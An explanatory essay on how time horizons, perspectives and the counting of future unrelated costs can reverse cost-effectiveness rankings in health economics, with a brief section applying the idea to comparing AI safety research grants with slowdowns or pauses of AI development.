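# How time horizon and accounting boundaries can reverse the ranking of AI safety interventions

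## What does a cost-benefit comparison count, and how can its answer reverse?

A cost-benefit comparison ranks different uses of money or effort by weighing what each achieves against what it uses up. Funders and governments face such choices in AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, when they decide whether to pay for technical research or press for slower development. The ranking depends partly on how far ahead the analyst looks and which later effects the analyst counts for each option. Health economists have argued over both points since at least the 1990s, mostly about treatments that keep people alive, and the terms used to discuss them come from that field.

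### Extra cost and extra benefit

Every number in the comparison is the difference between a future with the intervention and a future without it. Economists call the future without the intervention the counterfactual. *An Introduction to Costing and the Types of Costs* (Turner, Rivillas-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines incremental cost as the difference in cost between two competing interventions. It also advises analysts to ignore sunk costs, meaning money already spent that cannot be recovered, because these are the same under every option.

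Health economists usually measure benefits in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which account for both the length and the quality of life. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to fund, calculates QALYs by multiplying the time a person spends in each state of health by a quality weight for that state. One year in full health equals one QALY, as do two years in a state weighted at half of full health.

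POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives the example of Helen, a 55-year-old with a long-term condition. Her quality of life is 0.61, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to being dead. Without treatment, she lives three more years, which gives her 1.83 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). With treatment, she lives five years at 0.97, which gives her 4.85 QALYs, a gain of 3.02. Better health in the three years she would have lived anyway accounts for 1.08 of that gain. The other 1.94, nearly two-thirds, comes from the two years she lives only because of the treatment.

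Gained time here means time that exists only because of an intervention. Helen gains time by surviving. If a government delays a dangerous technology by six months, those six months without the technology are also gained time, even if nobody lives longer. Helen may develop diabetes in her fourth year, or go back to work. During the government's delay, researchers keep learning and patients keep waiting for any benefits the technology might have brought them. An analyst has to decide which of these events to attribute to the intervention.

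The cost-effectiveness ratio is a treatment's extra cost divided by the extra QALYs it provides, both measured against the best available alternative. The decision-maker compares this ratio with a threshold, the most it will pay for one QALY. NICE now uses £25,000 to £35,000, up from £20,000 to £30,000 before April 2026. The threshold reflects what the money could do elsewhere, since with a fixed budget, money for a new drug comes out of other people's care. Some researchers quoted by POST warn that too high a threshold would lose more health elsewhere in the NHS than the new treatment adds.

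Ratios are awkward for ranking. A negative one can mean that a treatment is cheaper and better than its rival, or that it is dearer and worse. With several options on the table, the analyst must also work out each ratio against the next best option in turn. Net benefit avoids both problems:

net benefit = (threshold × QALYs gained) − extra cost

An intervention is worth having if its net benefit is positive, and the best of several competing interventions is the one with the highest net benefit. *Compression systems for venous leg ulcers*, a cost-effectiveness study of bandages and similar treatments, reports net benefit for this reason and notes that it leads to the same recommendation as a full set of cost-effectiveness ratios. *Net Health Benefits* originally proposed the measure to handle uncertainty, because confidence intervals around a ratio are inappropriate in many situations.

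The threshold alone can decide a close comparison. *Cost-utility of NeuroSAFE-guided RARP Versus Standard RARP* compares two forms of robot-assisted surgery for prostate cancer. In the newer form, pathologists check tissue during the operation to help the surgeon spare nerves. At £25,000 per QALY, the net benefit of standard surgery is £38 higher (£13,425 versus £13,387). At £35,000, the net benefit of the newer form is £278 higher (£22,124 versus £21,846). Both leads are uncertain, because the confidence interval for the newer form's estimated gain of 0.03 QALYs runs from a slight loss to a gain of 0.21.

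### Where the counting stops

A treatment's effects continue long after it ends, so an analyst has to stop counting them somewhere. The accounting boundary is the line between the effects an evaluation includes and those it leaves out.

Part of that line is the time horizon, the point after which the evaluation stops counting. (AI researchers also use the phrase for something else, the length of task an AI system can complete.) NICE asks for a horizon long enough to reflect all important differences between the treatments, and for a lifetime horizon whenever the treatments lead to different survival. It accepts a shorter one if the treatments do not differ in mortality and their other differences end fairly soon. So treatments that extend life are evaluated over long horizons, which give the analyst the most later effects to include or omit.

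Within the horizon, the analyst also has to choose a perspective, which determines whose costs and benefits count. NICE counts health effects on patients and, where relevant, carers, but it counts only costs to the NHS and publicly funded social care, so it excludes a patient's lost wages. A societal perspective would include them, along with bus fares to the clinic and possibly effects on schools or courts.

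The choice of perspective can change the result a great deal. *An overview of the perspectives used in health economic evaluations* (Sittimart, Rattanavipapong and colleagues, 2024) collects examples from Vietnam, with results in dollars per disability-adjusted life-year (DALY) averted. The DALY is a unit of lost health common in studies of poorer countries. One example is a programme against dengue that releases mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that hinders the virus. The programme costs $708 per DALY averted from the health care provider's perspective and $420 from that of the whole health sector. From a societal perspective, it costs less than leaving things as they are and produces better health.

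Two vaccines in the same collection swap places when the accounting boundary widens. Rotavirus vaccination costs $1,777 per DALY averted from a health-system perspective, while Hib vaccination, which protects against a cause of childhood meningitis, costs $1,850 from a governmental one. From a societal perspective, Hib vaccination costs less, at $1,662 against $1,744 for rotavirus. This swap is not reliable evidence, because the two studies drew both their narrow and wide boundaries differently, and Sittimart and colleagues warn that direct comparison across perspectives can mislead. Still, someone comparing published ratios could rank either vaccine first.

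The last tool is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later effects get less weight than earlier ones. NICE applies 3.5% a year to both costs and health effects, and considers 1.5% in special cases. A high discount rate partly resembles a short horizon because it gives distant effects little weight, though it has no cut-off date.

### A worked example

Suppose a health service can fund only one of two treatments, and its threshold is £32,000 per QALY, which is within the range NICE uses. Treatment A costs £20,000 and prevents a death, adding one year of life in full health. Treatment B costs £30,000 and adds one QALY by improving the quality of years the patient would live anyway. This example ignores discounting to keep the arithmetic simple.

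| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs gained | 1 | 1 |
| Value at the threshold | £32,000 | £32,000 |
| Cost of treatment | £20,000 | £30,000 |
| Net benefit | £12,000 | £2,000 |
| Later unrelated care | £15,000 | £0 |
| Net benefit with that care counted | −£3,000 | £2,000 |

On the first count, A's net benefit is much higher than B's. But A's patient lives an extra year and during it needs £15,000 of care for conditions unrelated to the one A treats. If that care is counted as a cost of A, A's net benefit falls to minus £3,000. B's stays at £2,000 because B doesn't extend its patient's life and so adds no such costs.

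A wins under NICE's manual, which tells analysts to include costs in the added years only if they relate to the condition under treatment. Health economists have long disputed whether unrelated costs should be excluded. The sum in the example is realistic. Mokri, Kvamme and colleagues (2022), in *Future medical and non-medical costs and their impact on the cost-effectiveness*, estimated the unrelated medical cost that comes with each QALY gained by preventing a death. In the Netherlands, they put it at €14,200 for a 65-year-old and €22,200 for a 75-year-old. Their British figures are €8,100 and €10,100.

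A's net benefit in the table changed sign, from positive to negative, so A is now worse than doing nothing. Its rank also changed, because it fell behind B. Either change can happen without the other. David Meltzer considered both in *Accounting for future costs in medical cost-effectiveness analysis* (1997), which found that future costs may substantially alter the absolute and the relative cost-effectiveness of medical interventions, particularly when an intervention lengthens life more than it improves it.

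The size of the charge determines which of the two occurs. Before the charge, A is £10,000 ahead of B and £12,000 ahead of doing nothing. A charge of £11,000 would therefore put A behind B but leave it better than doing nothing. Above £12,000, A is worse than either alternative. Economists call these thresholds switching values, meaning the values of an uncertain input at which the preferred option changes. The British estimate for a 65-year-old is below £10,000, while the Dutch estimate for a 75-year-old is above £12,000.

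A net benefit can also change sign without changing the ranking. If B cost £45,000, its net benefit would be minus £13,000 from the start, so A, at minus £3,000, would still rank higher, although neither would be worth its cost.

The two reversals call for different decisions. After a sign change, the health service should keep its money for something else, even if A has no competitor. A rank change matters only when the service must choose between treatments. If its budget covers both, it can fund both without loss even though B now ranks above A.

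### When an omission changes the ranking

Most omissions are harmless. Any evaluation leaves out countless effects, and a critic who has found a missing one has not yet shown that the answer is wrong. Let N(A) and N(B) be the net benefits on the effects already counted, with A in the lead. Let U(A) and U(B) be the net value of whatever the analyst left out, negative where the omission is a cost. Counting the omitted effects puts B ahead exactly when

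U(B) − U(A) > N(A) − N(B)

An omitted item changes a ranking only if it favours the option that is behind by more than the existing gap. In the example, U(A) is minus £15,000 and U(B) is zero, so the omitted item favours B by £15,000. That is more than A's £10,000 lead, so the order reverses. Doing nothing always has a net benefit of zero, so replacing B with doing nothing lets the same test show whether an omitted item changes the sign of A's net benefit.

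An amount that is the same for both options drops out of the left side. Sunk costs are ignored for this reason, and the same reasoning applies to future costs. If both treatments had prevented a death and each survivor had needed £15,000 of later care, A's net benefit would be minus £3,000 and B's minus £13,000. A would still be £10,000 ahead, but both net benefits would have changed from positive to negative. A cost common to every option therefore doesn't affect which option is best, but it can determine whether any of them is worth choosing.

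Adding the same cost to every option doesn't change their ranking by net benefit, but it can reverse their ranking by cost per QALY. If one treatment costs £10,000 for half a QALY and another costs £50,000 for two QALYs, their ratios are £20,000 and £25,000 per QALY, so the smaller treatment ranks first. Adding £10,000 to the cost of each raises the ratios to £40,000 and £30,000, so the larger treatment ranks first. At a threshold of £32,000 per QALY, the larger treatment's net benefit is £8,000 higher both before and after the added cost.

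The test also applies to the omitted effects combined. Suppose that A's survivor does £8,000 worth of work during the extra year, which NICE's rules also exclude. If both the later care and the work are counted, A's net benefit is £5,000, and A is ahead of B again. An analyst who added only the medical bills would have reported a reversal that disappears once the work is counted too. Extending the boundary partway can therefore produce a worse ranking than not extending it, and the arithmetic doesn't show how far to extend it.

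### Interventions that buy time

Rankings of AI safety interventions can reverse in this way because so many of the interventions work by gaining time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that safety progress is slow enough for restraint on AI capabilities to matter, and that even if AI systems do most of the research on making other AI systems safe, "it still matters how much time they have." In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the rollout of more powerful tools, and the heads of other large AI companies joined the call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Amodei still rejects a full pause. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) favors one as soon as possible, partly to gain time for an international agreement. *Despite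 the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) predicts that a pause would break the momentum of investment and probably bring on a long AI winter. Almost everything these writers disagree about would happen during or after the months that a pause gains. A research grant that doesn't change the date of advanced AI gains no such months, so when it is compared with a pause, these effects count only for the pause, just as the survivor's medical bills counted only for treatment A.

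## Should a treatment be charged for the later costs of the people it saves?

Treatment A lost its lead because of £15,000 of later care. Health economists have disagreed since the 1970s about whether to count such care as a cost of the treatment. Weinstein and Stason recommended in 1977 that analysts always include it, but Russell argued in 1986 for leaving it out. Garber (1999) remarked in *Advances in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Health Interventions* that one of these practices is presumably wrong. As long as analysts follow both, nobody can properly compare their results.

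*Future Costs in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (de Vries, van Baal and Brouwer, 2018) divides these later costs into three kinds. For a patient who survives a heart attack, regular visits to a cardiologist are related medical costs. Treatment for a broken leg some years later is an unrelated medical cost, which arises only because the patient is still alive. Non-medical costs are what the patient consumes in food, housing and travel, minus what they produce by working. Hardly anyone disputes that related medical costs should count, but there is disagreement about whether to include the other two kinds.

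### A person paying for a longer life

In *Accounting for future costs in medical cost-effectiveness analysis*, Meltzer starts from one person who maximises lifetime utility, meaning they want the best possible life as a whole, counting both its length and what it contains. The person can save and borrow, so spending more at 80 leaves less to spend at 50. A simplified version with two periods, now and later, is enough to follow the reasoning.

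Let p be the chance of being alive in the later period. Anyone alive then will spend m on medical care and c on everything else, and will earn y. The person provides for this in advance by buying an annuity, a contract that pays out only to people who are still alive. Ignoring interest, a fair price for it is p × (m + c − y). A treatment that costs k and raises the chance of survival by Δp makes the annuity dearer as well, so in total it uses up

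k + Δp × (m + c − y)

The treatment is worth buying if the person values the extra chance of a later life at more than this. Every pound of m, whether it goes on a cardiologist or a broken leg, comes out of the same savings as every pound of c, so the person has no reason to count some of these pounds and ignore others. Meltzer therefore concludes that cost-effectiveness analysis agrees with lifetime utility maximisation only if it includes all future spending, medical and non-medical.

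Suppose a retired person who survives to the later period will need £5,000 of medical care and £15,000 of other goods, and will earn nothing. A £1,000 treatment that raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points costs £3,000 in total, because it adds £2,000 of expected later costs. Another £1,000 treatment makes the later period more comfortable without changing the chance of reaching it, so its total cost is £1,000. An analyst who looks only at the price of treatment would wrongly treat the two as equally costly, which favours the one that extends life.

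The error is largest for older patients, who need more medical care and mostly have no wages to offset its cost. Their later costs also come soon after treatment, so discounting reduces them less, as *Economic evaluation of health promotion interventions for older people* notes. For younger patients, the non-medical part can be a net gain. Danish research that de Vries and colleagues cite found that people produce more than they consume between the ages of 24 and 62. Leaving out both wages and consumption can therefore make saving a young worker look more expensive than it is.

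### When leaving the costs out does no harm

Garber and Phelps (1997), in *Economic foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis*, also began with one person maximising expected utility. Their article appeared in the same issue of the same journal as Meltzer's and came to a different conclusion. In their model, the most the person should pay for a QALY is

threshold = U₀ ÷ U₀′

where U₀ is the person's utility in the present period and U₀′ is the extra utility from one more pound of income in that period. The person should keep buying each kind of care until the next QALY from it costs exactly this much.

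They then added unrelated medical costs to the analysis. As Garber restates the result, the right threshold rises by a constant equal to the extra later spending divided by the extra QALYs. If every ratio rises by the same amount as the threshold, no decision changes. Suppose each QALY gained brings £15,000 of later care. An analyst who counts that care should be willing to pay £47,000 per QALY instead of £32,000. A treatment that costs £20,000 per QALY now appears to cost £35,000, still £12,000 below the threshold. So analysts can leave these costs out, provided that all of them do so and the threshold matches.

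The result depends on several assumptions.

- The later costs are unrelated in a strict sense: among people who reach a given age, those who had the treatment spend the same on health care at that age as those who did not.
- People receive the right amount of later care, meaning that they use it up to the point where its benefit equals its cost.
- Income in each period is fixed, and nobody moves money from one period to another.
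- Doctors can vary the amount of each treatment smoothly. Garber and Phelps think this holds more often than it seems to. A woman cannot have half a mammogram, but she can have one every two years instead of every year.

The first assumption suits an accident victim who loses a lot of blood and then recovers fully, but not preventive care, whose purpose is to change later spending. Many treatments fall in between. In *Future costs and the future of cost-effectiveness analysis* (2008), Garber and Phelps give the example of young adults treated for cancer, who have a higher risk of a second cancer later. They also admit that subsidised insurance undermines the second assumption, and suspect that in many situations subsidies cause more problems for cost-effectiveness analysis than unrelated costs do.

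The word "constant" is also a problem, because the amount added to the threshold is later spending per QALY, and a single amount works only if that spending is the same for every treatment. Treatment B, from the worked example, adds a QALY but no later care. With the costs counted and the threshold at £47,000, A's net benefit is still £12,000, but B's is £17,000, so B ranks first. With the costs left out and the threshold at £32,000, A ranks first. No adjustment to a single threshold can make these two rankings agree. De Vries and colleagues likewise object that the model does not properly handle the trade-off between longer life and better life. The result therefore holds for rankings of life-extending treatments for similar patients, but not when one treatment extends life and the other improves it, which is the comparison Meltzer was worried about.

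The two models differ in how the person pays for an extra year of life. In Garber and Phelps's model, each year brings its own income and the person spends it in that year, so someone who survives to 85 lives on that year's income and takes nothing from any other year. In Meltzer's, the person pays for the extra year out of the same lifetime resources, leaving less for the other years.

Lee (2008), in *Future costs in cost effectiveness analysis*, reproduced Meltzer's result and traced it to treating the budget as an annuity, which Lee considered problematic. Lee agreed with Garber and Phelps that analysts should count related costs and leave out unrelated ones, because counting unrelated costs distorts decisions. Meltzer replied, as did Feenstra and colleagues. De Vries and colleagues summarise the answer, which is that Lee's own budget leaves out the chance of survival. Extra years cost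 the person nothing in such a model, so it cannot show whether analysts should count the costs of those years.

Lee has a point about individuals, since few people turn all their savings into an annuity. But if the survivor doesn't pay for the 86th year, someone else does, whether it is a pension fund, the taxpayer or the person's children. In a country like Britain, the taxpayer pays for most of the medical care.

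### A health service with a fixed budget

NICE does not try to maximise anyone's lifetime utility, and its narrow perspective gives it no reason to charge a treatment for a survivor's food and rent. It might seem to have no reason to count the cost of the broken leg either, if the injury is unrelated to the treatment under review.

In *Future costs, fixed health care budgets, and the decision rules*, Van Baal, Meltzer and Brouwer modelled a decision-maker who wants only to get as many QALYs as possible from a fixed health care budget. The best decision rule still includes unrelated medical costs, because the service that saves a heart patient will later treat that patient's dementia out of the same budget. Every additional survivor leaves less money per person, and other patients lose health as a result.

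*Future unrelated medical costs need to be considered in cost effectiveness analysis* (van Baal and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of transcatheter aortic valve implantation, which replaces a heart valve without open surgery. An evaluation that followed NICE's rules put its cost at £16,100 per QALY for patients too ill for the usual operation, who are mostly over 75 and have several other illnesses. Including their later unrelated care raises the figure to £23,500. The procedure then costs about £37,000 per patient and gives each one 1.56 QALYs. If the NHS could have bought QALYs elsewhere at £20,000 each, the same money would have bought 1.85 QALYs for other patients. England has about 2,000 eligible patients, so treating them all would lose about 580 QALYs overall (the paper says almost 700, which is more than its own figures give).

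That calculation keeps the threshold at £20,000, but perhaps the threshold should change too, because some of the care that the NHS gives up would also have kept people alive. *Unrelated Future Costs and Unrelated Future Benefits* (Morton, Adler and colleagues, 2016) argues that an analyst who counts later care for the new treatment should also count it when estimating the threshold. This could undo the reversal. Suppose the care given up also extends lives, and each of its QALYs brings the same £7,400 of unrelated costs as the heart valve's. Cancelling that care then saves £27,400 for each QALY lost, and the heart valve at £23,500 is good value again. If the NHS would instead give up hip replacements, which mainly improve quality of life, the threshold stays near £20,000 and the heart valve is too expensive. The fixed-budget argument shows that unrelated medical costs are real costs to a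 health service, but whether counting them changes a decision depends on what the money would otherwise buy.

### Benefits without costs

Another argument for counting these costs does not depend on a model of budgets or utility. Analysts estimate how long and how well survivors will live from records of people who were receiving ordinary medical care. A child whom a vaccine saves from an early death will probably reach old age partly because doctors later treat an infection or set a broken bone. The QALYs credited to the vaccine already include the benefit of that later care, so an analyst who leaves out its cost is counting the benefit alone.

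Morton and colleagues describe the four possible combinations. For example, suppose treatment A's patient would have had only 0.4 QALYs in the added year without the £15,000 of later care, and the threshold is still £32,000.

| What the analyst counts of the later care | QALYs credited to A | Cost charged to A | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits only (usual practice) | 1 | £20,000 | £12,000 |
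| Benefits and costs | 1 | £35,000 | −£3,000 |
| Neither | 0.4 | £20,000 | −£7,200 |
| Costs only | 0.4 | £35,000 | −£22,200 |

Nobody recommends the approach in the last row. Morton and colleagues find it hard to see why the approach in the first row should be any more acceptable in principle, since it is just as lopsided.

Of the two consistent options, leaving out both the costs and the benefits of later care makes A look worse than counting both. The later care adds 0.6 QALYs for £15,000, or £25,000 per QALY, which is good value at this threshold. Counting both improves a treatment's result whenever the later care is worth its cost, so a treatment that is worth funding without the later care can fail under full accounting only if that care is poor value. This answers part of the worry that counting later care penalises saving lives, though full accounting can still remove an advantage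 that came from counting only one side.

Leaving out both sides is also very hard to do. The analyst would need to know how long, and in what health, people would live if they survived a heart attack but received no care for any other condition. Data from countries where people get little medical care are a poor guide, because the records are poor and people there face other dangers, such as infectious disease and bad sanitation. Dialysis is an exception, because patients whose kidneys have failed die without it. Even a perfect estimate would describe a future nobody intends, since no health service would refuse to set a child's broken arm because a vaccine had once saved the child's life.

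Some economists defend the usual practice by arguing that later care is a separate decision. If the NHS saves a 30-year-old in 2015, it has not agreed to pay for dementia care in 2065. Whoever runs the service then will decide, and the available treatments and their prices will be different. That is true, but the cardiologist's visits are also separate decisions, and these economists do count their cost. Morton and colleagues add that by 2065 the service may find it politically or ethically impossible to refuse the dementia care.

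Van Baal and colleagues illustrate this with a family in a poor country that has no health coverage. A 62-year-old member needs dialysis, which the family can just about afford, and she learns that she also has terminal cancer. The family could borrow for chemotherapy, but could repay the loan only if it weren't also paying for dialysis. With both bills, the children would have to leave school, and the family might go bankrupt and have to give up the dialysis anyway. An adviser who ignored the cost of dialysis because it has nothing to do with cancer would be giving terrible advice. The separate-decision argument works when people are both able and willing to refuse the later care, but this family, though able to refuse the dialysis, presumably wouldn't be willing to.

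### Food, rent and wages

Consistency is a weaker guide for non-medical costs. In *Should the consumption of survivors be included as a cost*, Nyman (2004) proposed three rules for deciding which costs belong in an analysis that measures benefits in QALYs. A cost should be included if it pays for something that directly produces the benefit being measured. It should be excluded if it produces some other benefit, even if the treatment caused it. It should be included if the treatment caused it and it benefits nobody. These rules include unrelated medical care, because it produces health, which QALYs measure, but exclude a survivor's holiday, because QALYs don't measure the pleasure of it. Nyman therefore argued, against Meltzer, that existing analyses should leave out survivors' consumption and earnings.

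Whether this is right depends on what people consider when they help researchers set the quality weights. Liljas, Karlsson and Stålhammar (2008), in *On future non-medical costs in economic evaluations*, observe that no QALY questionnaire explicitly includes consumption or leisure. A respondent asked to imagine living with heart disease might assume their income would stay the same or that it would fall. De Vries and colleagues review experiments in which some respondents considered lost work and leisure unprompted, usually with little effect on their answers. In one experiment, telling people to consider consumption and leisure made no difference, but those who did so unprompted gave lower values. QALYs therefore capture the benefits of consumption and leisure inconsistently at best.

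Some consumption counts as a cost even under Nyman's first rule. People need food to stay healthy, and clean water and safer roads have lengthened lives just as medicine has. To apply the rule consistently, an analyst would have to charge a treatment for a survivor's bread but not for restaurant meals, and nobody has a good way to draw that line.

Nyman (2011) later argued in *Measurement of QALYS and the welfare implications of survivor consumption* that survivors' purchases must on the whole do more good than they cost, because people buy things when they expect the benefit to exceed the price. This doesn't hold for medical care, where someone else usually pays and the patient can't easily judge the result. If Nyman is right, counting survivors' consumption in full, benefits included, would make life-extending treatments look better. An analyst who combines Meltzer's rule with ordinary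 QALYs subtracts only the cost, as in the costs-only row of the table. De Vries and colleagues reply that even if the gain from survivors' consumption is always positive, it may be larger for some treatments than for others, so ignoring it could still put them in the wrong order.

Meltzer's rule would be correct if the measure of benefit captured everything a person gets from life. Bleichrodt and Quiggin (1999), in *Life-cycle preferences over consumption and health*, give conditions under which cost-effectiveness analysis is consistent with a full cost-benefit analysis. Lifetime utility must be the sum of the utilities of separate periods, and each period's utility must be the utility of health multiplied by the utility of consumption. The utility of consumption must also stay constant from one period to the next, which is unlikely for anyone who expects to retire or become seriously ill.

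Lee and Meltzer also disagreed about what to subtract from consumption. Lee wanted to subtract pensions and income from savings as well as wages, which matters a great deal for the elderly. Meltzer answered that, for society as a whole, a pension only moves money from one person to another, so it is neither a cost nor a gain. Meltzer's answer fits the societal perspective better, since a pensioner's food uses the same resources whoever pays for it.

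Better measurement would not settle every dispute over which costs to count. In *In defence of societal sovereignty* (2006), Richardson and Olsen reply to Nyman that the choice is social rather than technical. A society may well want its public health service to ignore some real benefits, including any that would lead the service to favour the wealthy. Fully accounting for consumption could favour them, because a rich survivor has more to enjoy. Counting wages favours people who work over people who don't. These are reasons to leave non-medical items out deliberately, but they don't apply to treating the broken leg, which takes money from other patients whatever the survivor's income.

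### Patients who are old or costly to care for

Counting later costs has consequences that many people dislike. Klarman, in *The Road to Cost Effectiveness Analysis*, recalls that economists sometimes valued a health programme by its patients' future earnings minus their future consumption. Care for the aged is bound to fail that test, and most decision-makers were not prepared to act on that finding. Counting only medical costs is milder but still disadvantages older patients with several illnesses. Morton and colleagues add that it may also disadvantage people with diseases such as pancreatic cancer, which would otherwise kill them quickly and at fairly low cost.

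Kidney patients are the hardest case. Suppose a year on dialysis costs £35,000 and the patient's quality of life during it is 0.6. At £32,000 per QALY, that year is worth £19,200. A statin that kept the patient alive for another year would then fail the cost-effectiveness test even if it were free, because the added year costs £15,800 more than it is worth. Grima and colleagues argued in 2012 for excluding dialysis costs from evaluations of other treatments for these patients. Van Baal and colleagues share the intuition that it would be wrong to refuse kidney patients a drug that everyone else can have. They still think the cost should be counted, because the money comes from the care of other patients, who lose health even though nobody can identify them.

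In the dialysis example, the problem is the threshold more than the cost of dialysis. A health service that pays £35,000 for a year of dialysis at a quality weight of 0.6 already values a QALY for these patients at £58,000 or more. If it valued the statin's QALYs slightly above that figure, a cheap statin would count as cost-effective even with the full cost of dialysis included. De Vries and colleagues similarly suggest giving decision-makers all the costs and letting them use a higher threshold for groups they have reason to favour. The public can then see how much extra the service is paying, and for whom.

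Leaving out later costs is also a poor way to help the elderly. It helps patients who need treatment to survive, partly at the expense of patients who need a new hip or pain relief, many of whom are just as old and just as ill. Meltzer's finding about older populations concerned this comparison between treatments that extend life and treatments that improve its quality.

### Whether the estimates are good enough

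*Consensus-based cross-European recommendations for the identification, measurement and valuation of costs* reports that a European panel of experts agreed unanimously to count related future costs but split evenly on unrelated ones. Those against counting unrelated costs objected that the calculations need many assumptions. The study's steering committee still recommended counting unrelated costs for treatments that extend life, because they are a real use of resources.

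Analysts can estimate these costs without predicting which diseases a survivor will get. Meltzer suggested in 1997 that they use average medical spending at each age, which covers all diseases. They multiply it by the extra chance of being alive at that age and, where the treated disease makes up a large part of spending, subtract its share to avoid counting it twice. Mokri and colleagues describe a further adjustment for the last year of life, when people use the most care. A treatment that saves a life postpones that expensive year rather than adding a second one. Simple averages by age don't account for this, so they overstate the treatment's later costs.

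Cost estimates for 2065 will still be wrong, perhaps badly. But the survival figures on the benefit side also assume that future care will resemble today's, and analysts accept them. Leaving the costs out amounts to estimating them at zero, which is further from the truth than almost any figure an analyst would produce. Counting both related and unrelated costs also avoids the guesswork of separating them. One of Morton and colleagues' reviewers asked whether anyone knows enough about rheumatoid arthritis to say which cancers and heart conditions are unrelated to it.

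A poor estimate of these costs matters little if they are too small to change a decision. In 2008 Garber and Phelps speculated that leaving out unrelated costs would probably have little effect, because elderly people with chronic diseases account for so much of health spending. The heart-valve figures are already evidence against this as a general rule.

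## How much does counting those costs change, and what do official guidelines require?

Smoking is a good test of how much later costs matter, because quitting prevents several expensive diseases but also gives people more years to develop others. Barendregt, Bonneux and van der Maas (1997), in *The health care costs of smoking*, estimated that if every smoker quit at once, Dutch health spending would fall at first, but after about 15 years it would be higher than if people had kept smoking.

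### Smoking and obesity

Barendregt and colleagues began their estimate with three life tables, which track how many members of a population are alive at each age and which diseases they have. The tables covered smokers, nonsmokers, and the actual Dutch mix of the two. The team then attached the cost of care to each age and disease, using Dutch health spending for 1988.

At any given age, smokers cost more to care for, by as much as 40% among men aged 65 to 74. But care costs the most in old age, and fewer smokers live that long. Half of male nonsmokers are alive at 80, compared with 21% of male smokers. Over a whole life, care costs $83,400 for a male nonsmoker and $72,700 for a male smoker.

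The life tables compare people who never smoked with people who always did, so they don't show how quickly spending would change. The researchers therefore projected spending year by year for the whole population if everyone quit. Men's health spending drops by up to 2.5% as fewer former smokers fall ill. From about the fifth year the saving shrinks, because people who would have died are growing old instead. Yearly spending passes its original level around year 15 and eventually settles about 7% above it.

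Cumulative spending after everyone quits stays below what it would have been until year 26. An analysis covering 20 years would therefore find that quitting saves money, while one covering 30 years would find that it costs money. Discounting delays the crossover to year 31 at a rate of 3% and to year 37 at 5%. At 10%, the crossover takes more than 50 years, if it happens at all.

*Lifetime Medical Costs of Obesity* (van Baal, Polder and colleagues, 2008), a later Dutch study, added obesity to the comparison. It simulated three groups of 1,000 people from age 20 until the last member died. The healthy group had never smoked and had a normal weight, the obese group had never smoked, and the smokers had a normal weight.

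| Group | Years of life left at 20 | Lifetime health costs per person | Part spent on diseases not linked to smoking or weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 64.4 | €281,000 | €236,000 |
| Obese | 59.9 | €250,000 | €195,000 |
| Smokers | 57.4 | €220,000 | €172,000 |

Obese people cost more than healthy people at every age, and their diabetes care alone cost €9,000 per person over a lifetime, compared with €2,000 for healthy people. Healthy people still had the highest total lifetime costs, because they lived longer and needed more care for everything else. The ranking stayed the same in all seven alternative scenarios, including one that excluded nursing homes.

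If prevention turned the obese group into the healthy one, spending would be lower for about 50 years and higher afterwards. An earlier study by Allison and colleagues found that obesity raises lifetime costs. Van Baal and colleagues think this is partly because Allison's team stopped counting at age 85, before some of the most expensive years. Discounting also makes later costs count for less. At 3% a year, the extra lifetime cost of preventing obesity falls from €31,000 per person to about €1,800, and at rates above 4.7% prevention saves money.

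In *Does Preventing Obesity Lead to Reduced Health-Care Costs?*, a commentary published with the study, McPherson (2008) warned against applying these lifetime figures to whole populations. An obese population costs much more than a lean one with the same mix of ages. A health minister who expects obesity to rise over the next 30 years should therefore expect higher bills, even though each obese person may cost less over a lifetime. The two findings are compatible because the simulation also shows obesity costing more over that period.

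The lifetime result may not hold in every country. A nationwide cohort study from 2024, *Impact of Healthy Lifestyle Factors on Life Expectancy*, estimated lifetime spending of $60,395 for smokers and $58,821 for nonsmokers, the reverse of the Dutch order. The gap was wider for weight, with estimates of $62,474 for people outside the optimal range and $53,336 for people within it. The outcome depends on how steeply costs rise with age and how much long-term care the figures include, which is a lot in the Dutch case.

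Prevention can still be worthwhile even on the Dutch results, which show spending changing from a saving to a cost, because net benefit also includes the health gained. In the 2008 study, making an obese person healthy adds about €6,900 in later care costs for each extra year of life, and making a smoker healthy adds about €8,700, assuming free prevention and no discounting. At a threshold of €20,000 per QALY, even an extra year lived at half of full health is worth €10,000, more than either cost. Barendregt and colleagues were also certain that an effective antismoking policy would be good value, and thought that its effect on public budgets should matter very little.

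### Three treatments in England and Wales

When a health service is deciding whether to fund a treatment, the useful figure is how much later care raises the cost per QALY. *Cured Today, Ill Tomorrow* (Perry-Duxbury, Asaria and colleagues, 2020) calculated this for three treatments that NICE had already recommended. It followed Meltzer's method, using average NHS spending at each age, and adjusted for double counting and the last year of life.

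| Treatment | Age at start | Years of life gained per QALY | Cost per QALY before | Cost per QALY after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osimertinib for lung cancer | 62 | 2.03 | £42,956 | £47,225 | 10% |
| Midostaurin for leukaemia | 48 | 1.14 | £38,033 | £40,594 | 7% |
| Heart valve without open surgery | 80 | 1.45 | £16,905 | £23,507 | 39% |

(These percentages come from the paper's detailed results. Its abstract gives a range of 7% to 13%, which doesn't cover the heart valve.)

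The amount added to the ratio is roughly

yearly cost of unrelated care × years of life gained ÷ QALYs gained

Unrelated care costs a little over £2,000 per added year for both cancer drugs, but osimertinib's patients live those years in worse health, so they gain one QALY from about two added years. The NHS therefore pays for nearly twice as much unrelated care per QALY with osimertinib as with midostaurin. The heart valve has the largest increase, mainly because its patients are about 80, an age when a year of care costs more. Many of them also have diabetes, and without an adjustment for that, the increase would be 32%.

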